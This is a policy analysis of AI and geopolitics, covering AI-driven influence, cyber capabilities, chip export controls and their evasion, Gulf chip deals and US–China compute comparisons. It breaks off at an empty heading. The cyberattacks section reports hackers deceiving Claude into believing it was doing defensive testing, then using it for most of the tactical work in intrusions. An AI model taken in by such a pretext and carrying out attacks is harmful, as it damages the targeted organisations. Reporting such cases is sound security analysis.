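A large, rich country rarely lacks the money to influence a small one. Suppose the country leading in AI offers a country with a GDP of $100 billion an annual subsidy worth 5% of its GDP. That would cost $5 billion a year, or less than 0.02% of a $30 trillion economy, which is about the size of America's. The US can already afford such offers, so growing tenfold would add little to its power over any one small country. In 2019 Denmark refused to sell Greenland to the US, even though the US economy was about 60 times as large as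 Denmark's.

Extra wealth matters more when two powers bid against each other for a small country's support. If their economies are equal, the small country can use one power's offer to get a better one from the other. If one economy becomes ten times as large as the other and both powers will spend the same share of their income, the richer power can always outbid the poorer one.

AI infrastructure gives its supplier especially strong influence because customers keep needing new chips and models after the sale. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Beijing gains influence over poorer countries this way, and US officials have the same fear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in August 2025 that he did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", referring to China's overseas infrastructure programme. A government that controls the companies running the data centres may also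 be able to monitor the data passing through them.

The target country can screen foreign investment and refuse to sell companies it may need later. It can also take assets back, as oil states did in the 1970s, but that would work less well with AI. An oil well keeps producing under a new owner, but a government that seizes a data centre can't force the former owner to supply the next model.

### Cyberattacks and first access

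A country that leads in AI needs little beyond the model, some skilled operators and enough computing power to turn that lead into cyber strength. It can look for weaknesses in other countries' software before anyone else has a tool that can find them. Defenders can use the same tool to repair those weaknesses, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 for this reason. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries have access. A limited release like this is a form of influence, because whoever controls the model decides which countries can repair their systems early.

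Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. This assumes that the company would have given the model to the government before defenders elsewhere got it, and that the government would have used it to attack.

Good evidence supports the second assumption. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the hackers deceived Claude into believing it was doing defensive testing, then had it do an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

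The first assumption is harder to test. Z.ai later released its own cyberattack-capable model to everyone, but by then an American model had already shown what was possible, so Beijing would have gained less from secrecy than it would have in April.

The hacking campaign also weakens the case for relying on a lead, because the hackers used an American model. A country that is behind can use the leader's models until the developer notices. The US government has also sought early access to models, through an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary system in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. American agencies could use that time to protect infrastructure or to prepare attacks.

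Cyber capabilities are more useful for spying and sabotage than for making threats, because a government that reveals which systems it can break into helps the target find and fix the flaw, while a vague threat may not be believed. The advantage also shrinks as rivals get similar models, although intruders who entered a network in the first few months may stay there long after the flaw they used is fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar failings such as default passwords and unpatched software. Fixing those would stop many attacks but would protect less against a model that can find new flaws, as Mythos Preview did.

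### Military strength

Anthropic also says that the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it does not say how many of these systems the military has or how well they perform. The claim is believable, since the US military also buys commercial AI, but it is weak evidence that China has gained a military advantage.

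Anthropic says a government could deploy a new AI ability within weeks, which may be true of software for hacking or for existing drones. But if the country leading in AI wanted ten times as many drones, it would need factories, batteries, and people or robots to maintain them. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* treats converting resources into combat power as a separate problem that depends on industrial capacity, logistics and finance. A country with slightly worse AI but far more factories could win a long war, particularly if it could also cut off the leader's supply of magnets.

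Nuclear weapons also limit how much power an AI lead gives a country over its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that some writers expect powerful AI to upset nuclear deterrence. To do that, the leading country would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons, or intercept those that survived, and it could never fully test the plan beforehand. A rival that feared this might also act before the leading country was ready.

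### Countries that build no frontier models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that most countries outside the US and China will by default bear AI's risks and miss most of its benefits. They will face cyberattacks and job losses wherever the models come from, while much of the profit and all of the control stay abroad. He fears they will eventually be unable to refuse a demand for land, resources or military bases.

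He doesn't think a lead of a few months is always decisive. If American AI discovers a new material three months before European AI does, and a factory needs two years to start making it, the lead hardly matters. It matters more if production speeds up too, or if the leader patents each discovery before anyone else can make the same one.

Falling prices and the short lag between leading models and open-weight ones in 2026 suggest a better outcome for these countries than Leicht expects. He thinks the lag will grow because developers will keep more of their best models private, leaving less for others to copy.

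Open-weight models also protect a country less against cyberattacks than against high prices. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get in taking over a simulated company network, which required 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Moonshot has since released a better model, but a country relying on open-weight models would probably still face attackers with stronger ones. It would also need its own chips to run them, and the US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

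Countries without frontier developers have some leverage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that they can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. A few of these countries also control inputs that the leaders need, such as ASML's lithography machines in the Netherlands and advanced memory chips in South Korea. Leicht adds that after an AI designs a new drug, somebody still has to run the trials and manufacture the drug, and Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at such work.

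But these levers work slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing chip factories could keep running for some time, and the damage would build up as the leader failed to expand. The US, by contrast, cut off Fable 5 in a day, so a small country might give in before its own export cutoff began to hurt the leader.

Leicht's preferred plan is for these countries to host data centres for American AI companies in return for access to the same models at the same time as American customers. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington for the host countries. The June order gives reason to doubt this plan, because Anthropic complied the same day even though it disagreed with the order and had paying customers abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski want the US to guarantee access for its allies, and they advise those allies to run models on computers they control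 and to fix basic security flaws whatever Washington promises.

The most ambitious option is for allied democracies to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around three million advanced chips. By Davidson's figures, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have a combined economic output about equal to that of the US, so they could afford it. But they would have to buy the chips from American companies, and their engineers would at first need American coding models. Leicht suggests that the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory if Washington refused to supply them. He doubts that they will attempt the project, and he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the price.

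## How chip export controls work and how they are evaded

Since October 2022, the US has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It can do this because only a few companies make these products, and nearly all are in the US or in countries friendly to it. Allied countries would be using the same method if they withheld chipmaking machines from the US.

### Why chips are the point of control

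Chips are easier to control than anything else a frontier model needs. Anyone can copy an idea from a research paper, and China has its own engineers, data and electricity. But chips are physical goods that someone has to ship, and a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World's Factory* divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on sale. AMD is its main competitor, and Google designs chips mostly for its own data centres. TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips in Taiwan, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC does much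 of the packaging that joins the two.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over many chips made abroad with American software or equipment. Nvidia may therefore need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the US.

### Taking one chip through a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of these rules and issues the licences. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters.

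The main measure of power is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set limits for sales to China of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read from its memory. The Bureau reviews license applications for chips below both limits case by case. For chips above either limit, it applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will almost always refuse.

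| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence policy for China since January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200s. The chip passes both performance tests. Nvidia must also certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. Its total H200 shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the US.

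The application must also show that the sale complies with the rules on military users. The Shanghai company must screen its own customers, and Nvidia must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Before the chips leave the US, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that they are no more powerful than Nvidia said. The Bureau and other agencies then approve or refuse the sale.

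The same company would face a presumption of denial if it ordered the chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia or if the chips were already in Singapore, because the easier policy covers only exports from the US to users in China or Macau.

The laboratory test checks the chip's performance but can't show who will use it later. For that, the Bureau depends largely on a Chinese company's promise to screen its customers, and the Chinese government may be able to override such a promise.

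### From the first controls to the H200

The original rules, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a limit on processing performance per square millimetre, so that companies couldn't get round the rules by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones.

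Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. The H20 is poor for training large models, but its fast memory makes it useful for running them.

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended chip controls to the whole world and added controls on the trained parameters of some closed models. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, describes its three tiers: close allies had unrestricted access, more than 120 other countries had national limits, and China and other embargoed countries had no access. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the framework was also meant to keep most AI data centres in the US and allied countries. The Trump administration called the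 framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

The next reversal was the H20 ban, which lasted from April to July 2025. Nvidia warned investors that the ban could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

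Nvidia's H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20, measured by total processing performance (TPP). In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 implemented this policy. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule came alongside a new chip tariff with the same performance limits. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the US for testing, so the government can tax them as imports.

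The rule allows sales, but China can still block them. In late February 2026 Nvidia said it had licences for small numbers of H200s but had earned nothing from them, and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

### Subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company that can't import a chip might have a subsidiary in another country buy it. Since 17 November 2023 the US has required a licence for such sales. The 2025 diffusion framework moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security then announced it would not enforce. Some exporters concluded, whether sincerely or out of self-interest, that the requirement on subsidiaries had lapsed too.

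On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporting these items to a subsidiary anywhere still requires a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them "until further notice".

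China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance clarified an existing rule. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed, either with each other or with critics, about whether there had ever been a loophole. The legal text supports the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but a requirement that still needed explaining a year later was probably not stopping many sales.

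Nobody has published a reliable count of those sales. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* repeats a figure of "hundreds of thousands", which comes from one unnamed source in the South China Morning Post. The headline uses the figure for chips, but the text uses it for servers, which typically hold eight chips each. The figure suggests that the trade is large, but it is weak evidence for anything more precise.

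### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a foreign data centre, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. The Bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power in this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

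Some of these arrangements are large. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. These are individual deals that journalists discovered, so the total is probably much larger.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such rentals under export law (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The administration later issued its own rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 15 November, filed for public inspection the next day as RIN 0694-AK50, and put into force on 19 November. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the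 Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented in their experience (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips in a data centre and leaves most of the earlier opinion on cloud services unchanged. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case.

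Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across one data centre or several working as a single network. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The Indonesian deal would be roughly seven times the limit, and ByteDance's more than a hundred times.

The threshold is low compared with the needs of frontier developers, but it still allows useful work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. With 750 H200s, a customer could stay below the threshold and repeat that run in about five months instead of two. The customer could also try renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be hard for any one of them to notice.

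Another gap is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The Bureau argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model at other times, so an operator has to know what its customers are running as well as who they are.

The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence if their suppliers file reports, the first of which were due on 1 December, according to Gayed. So an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This gives American business a reason to support the rule and Malaysians a reason to resent it. The Bureau also threatens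 countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse position in the American licensing system.

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is strong for a company that wants the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Operators may also challenge the rule because, as Morrison Foerster points out, its position on whether some earlier arrangements were legal is contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

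The same document formally repealed the diffusion framework, including its controls on model parameters.

### Megaspeed

The best-known dispute over South-East Asian data centres concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that separated from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law.

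Megaspeed faces two separate allegations. The first is that it sent restricted chips to China, which would be smuggling, and the second is that it is under Chinese control or serves mainly Chinese customers. Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal at the time, but selling chips without a licence to a company with a Chinese parent was not. Megaspeed has said that it follows the law. Nvidia said that its own checks had found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that answer, but the fact that Megaspeed is under investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing.

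Under the November 2026 rule, a company like this would need a licence for large rentals to Chinese customers even if every chip stayed where it was supposed to be. Investigators would no longer have to prove that hardware had crossed a border, but they would still have to identify the customers.

### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company in a country with looser rules, then send them on to China with false papers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips reached China this way in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200, they had as much processing power as about 940,000 H20s.

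Other evidence suggests the trade is substantial. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips were sold in China in the three months after the H20 ban. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and whose members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. They allege that the group set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The charges do not establish guilt, and the $2.5 billion figure overstates what reached China because it includes everything the company bought.

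More inspectors could catch more diverted chips. In 2025 the US had one export control officer to cover South-East Asia and Australia. The proposed Chip Security Act would instead require chips to have a built-in way of detecting diversion, for example by reporting roughly where they are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, opposed the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could reduce trust in American chips. Its members would bear the costs, but the concern about trust is reasonable, because a foreign army or bank may not want a chip that sends information to its maker.

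Another method is to deceive the manufacturer about who the chips are for. Huawei, which the US has barred from using TSMC since 2020, obtained processors that TSMC had made for what appeared to be a different customer. Government officials told the think tank CSIS that Huawei obtained more than two million, enough for about a million of its best AI chips at the time. If that is right, this may have supplied China with more chips than a year of smuggling, although each was less powerful than an H100.

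The US responded in January 2025 by presuming that any advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is in a country to which exports need a licence. Factories have good technical information about the chips they make, so this check should be more reliable than a buyer's promise, but a front company can still lie about who ordered them.

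### Distillation

A developer can distill a leading company's model by training its own on that model's answers to many thousands of questions, which requires no smuggled or rented hardware from the company. The answers can include worked solutions to mathematics problems or complete records of how the model used software to finish a task. Training on them spares the developer much of the trial and error that the leading company paid for.

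In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. These claims come from the companies themselves, and both have lobbied for action against their Chinese competitors.

Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of data for AI training. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. Distillation therefore can't replace the first, most expensive stage of training, but a small set of excellent examples can greatly improve a model in the later stages. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has contributed to any Chinese model, because the developers don't publish their training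 data and the internet is full of text generated by American models.

Chip controls limit distillation only indirectly, by restricting the chips a copier needs to train and run the new model. AI companies can defend against it directly by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions. Copiers can evade these checks by spreading their questions over more accounts or buying access from resellers. A company could also hide its model's reasoning or keep its best model private, but either step would make its service less useful to ordinary customers.

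### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

The US is also selling advanced chips to authoritarian states, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Hereditary rulers govern both countries, and voters cannot remove them. Both countries have money, cheap energy and land, and want to become centres of AI.

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Nvidia also agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

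Supporters of selling chips to Gulf states argue that these countries will build data centres anyway, and will turn to Huawei if the US refuses. A Gulf state that relies on American chips needs Washington's approval for each new generation, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, for example, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. However, Huawei was struggling to make enough chips for China, which weakened the threat to buy from it instead.

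The arrangement could also weaken American influence. If a large share of the world's AI computing power moved to Abu Dhabi, American companies would depend on the UAE's rulers for electricity and permits. Data centres in the region are also at risk from war. In March 2026 Amazon said drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

Officials are mostly concerned about leakage to China, either as smuggled chips or as rented computing power. Smuggling a few chips out of a well-guarded campus with an American operator would be difficult, and the loss would be easy to notice. Remote access is the more serious problem, because a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a local company. The November 2026 rule covers Gulf data centres too, so they need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

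There is less protection against misuse by the Gulf governments themselves. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed the UAE was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The app's creators denied this. An American cloud company could refuse to run such a system in Abu Dhabi, at some risk to its business there, but no American company could do so if G42 or Humain owned the chips and ran an open-weight model on them.

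In November 2025, the Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain their first large approvals, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement mentioned no limits on domestic surveillance. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement. Each company's allowance was still more than a hundred times what the November 2026 rule treats as significant for a Chinese customer.

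The UAE has also promised large investments in the US, which makes it harder to tell whether the US government is granting licences because the security conditions are adequate or because it wants the investment.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a general exemption. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restored licence requirements for several country groups, including D:4, which contains both countries. The exclusion for companies with American parents applies only to the five newly added countries, so even Microsoft needs a licence to send advanced chips to Abu Dhabi. The US government can therefore slow or stop future deliveries if it finds a breach, but chips already delivered will keep working.

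## Whether export controls keep authoritarian states behind

Supporters say chip controls slow China's frontier developers, hold back its armed forces, limit repression and preserve an American economic lead. The controls could do one of these things and fail at the others. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that analysts who haven't defined success tend to measure whatever is easy to count.

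| Goal | What would count as success | Computing power that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow frontier development | Chinese developers reach each level of ability later than they would have without controls | The largest training cluster |
| Limit military use | China's armed forces have fewer or weaker AI systems than they would have had | Enough to train a strong model, and much less to run it |
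| Limit repression | Police and censors watch and punish fewer people than they would have | A small share of China's supply |
| Preserve an economic lead | AI does more work in the US, relative to China, than it would have, and the gain exceeds the cost of the controls | The national total |

Every row compares the real world with one that had no controls, which nobody can observe.

CSIS stresses the size of a country's largest cluster because a country with far fewer chips overall can still train a leading model if it devotes enough of them to the task. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) stresses the total number of chips because the number of "virtual employees" an economy can use depends on how many chips it has to run them.

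### How much computing power each country has

Anthropic's paper on 2028 projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both figures come from McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the performance it had announced for them.

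Anthropic used the case most favourable to Huawei, which assumes 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. That is twice as many as in McGuire's middle case, which already follows the high end of public estimates. In the middle case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

Epoch AI reached a similar result in September 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei could get for its chips. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with as much processing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% allowing for error in Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's software is less mature, so the difference in practice is probably larger.

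These figures compare what two companies make in one year. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design, which would widen the American lead, and the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent, which would narrow it.

Anthropic also says that if the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It attributes this figure to an unnamed study, so the assumptions are hard to check. Other estimates vary widely. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) considers only computing power produced in 2026, under different export policies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. CSIS counted chips, and expected the US to have 14.3 million and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025.

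| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McGuire, high case for Huawei | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 times |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 26 times |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026, with unlimited H200 exports | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
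| Anthropic, citing an unnamed study | Access to computing power under tighter rules | 11 times |
| RAND | Total computing power | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Computing power added since 2022 | 7 times |
| CSIS | Number of chips at the end of 2025 | 3 times |

The advantage over China is smaller in total computing power than in new production because China bought many American chips legally and smuggled in others. It is smallest in the number of chips because weak chips count as much as strong ones. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips in CSIS's count were H20s or similar models, and an H20 has only 15% of an H100's processing power.

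China's total computing power is uncertain. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up the supply of chips and another separately estimated demand. Both arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, but ChinaTalk cautions that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Much of China's computing power comes from getting around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货*, the Chinese technology commentator 大G看科技 (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese companies will be able to use the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s in foreign data centres by the end of 2026. That is more computing power than Huawei will produce that year. For the next year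 or two, enforcement could therefore affect China's supply more than Huawei's progress does.

CSIS thought China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model needed millions, perhaps by 2030. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Comparing single sites does not show how much computing power Chinese developers can use, since they also train models on American chips abroad.

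### Shortages in China and unsold H200s

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the rule on remote access came out in November 2026.

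Executives may exaggerate a chip shortage to win state support or excuse a weak product, so Moonshot's behaviour is better evidence than executives' statements. According to 大G看科技, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after releasing its K3 model because it lacked the computing power to serve them. A company is unlikely to turn away paying customers just to exaggerate a shortage. But American companies also want more chips than Nvidia can make, so a shortage in China isn't proof that export controls caused it.

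AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" while they tried to build their own chips. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind".

Chinese companies may still lack chips even though they have placed few orders. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s earlier, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China. Part of the shortage therefore results from Beijing's decision to block imports.

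McGuire explained Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. Washington then approved the far better H200, but Beijing was still blocking it almost a year later. It now looks more likely that China's leaders are willing to accept slower AI progress to build a domestic chip industry, though they may instead be holding out for Blackwells.

### China's own chip industry

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips leads China to develop its own more effectively. Five years ago, Nvidia dominated China's AI chip market and Chinese developers built their software around its products, according to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, describes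 a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. But engineers who took apart its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output that year would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

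Processors are the other limit. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's new chips for 2026 have less processing power than its earlier 910C. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, when Huawei plans to start stacking layers of processor circuits.

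Controls on chipmaking machines and memory cause most of these problems. A ban on finished chips, by contrast, sends more customers to Huawei. So far this has not helped Huawei much, because it already has more customers than it can supply. Liang (2026) reported in August that Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out in China, even though domestic products could not fully replace the H200. Once Huawei has spare capacity, sales that Nvidia loses could go to Huawei. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, therefore opposes sweeping chip bans but supports the controls on chipmaking machines that the US coordinates with Japan and the Netherlands.

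Self-sufficiency is also a poor measure of whether China is catching up, because China could reach Ren's target and still fall further behind the US. Suppose a country imports ten units of computing power and makes none. If it loses the imports and learns to make two units, its self-sufficiency rises from zero to 100%, even though it has only a fifth of the computing power it had before.

Over a longer period the critics have a better case. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Huawei's capacity is shrinking relative to Nvidia's, but predicts that any gap that controls create will close before long, because export controls have rarely stopped a technology from eventually spreading. Britain's bans on exporting machinery are one example. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before the controls, so it would have pursued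 independence anyway.

The value of the controls therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives around 2030, a delay of a few years could cover the whole critical period. If it takes until 2045, China will have had two decades to build its own machines.

### Doing more with fewer chips

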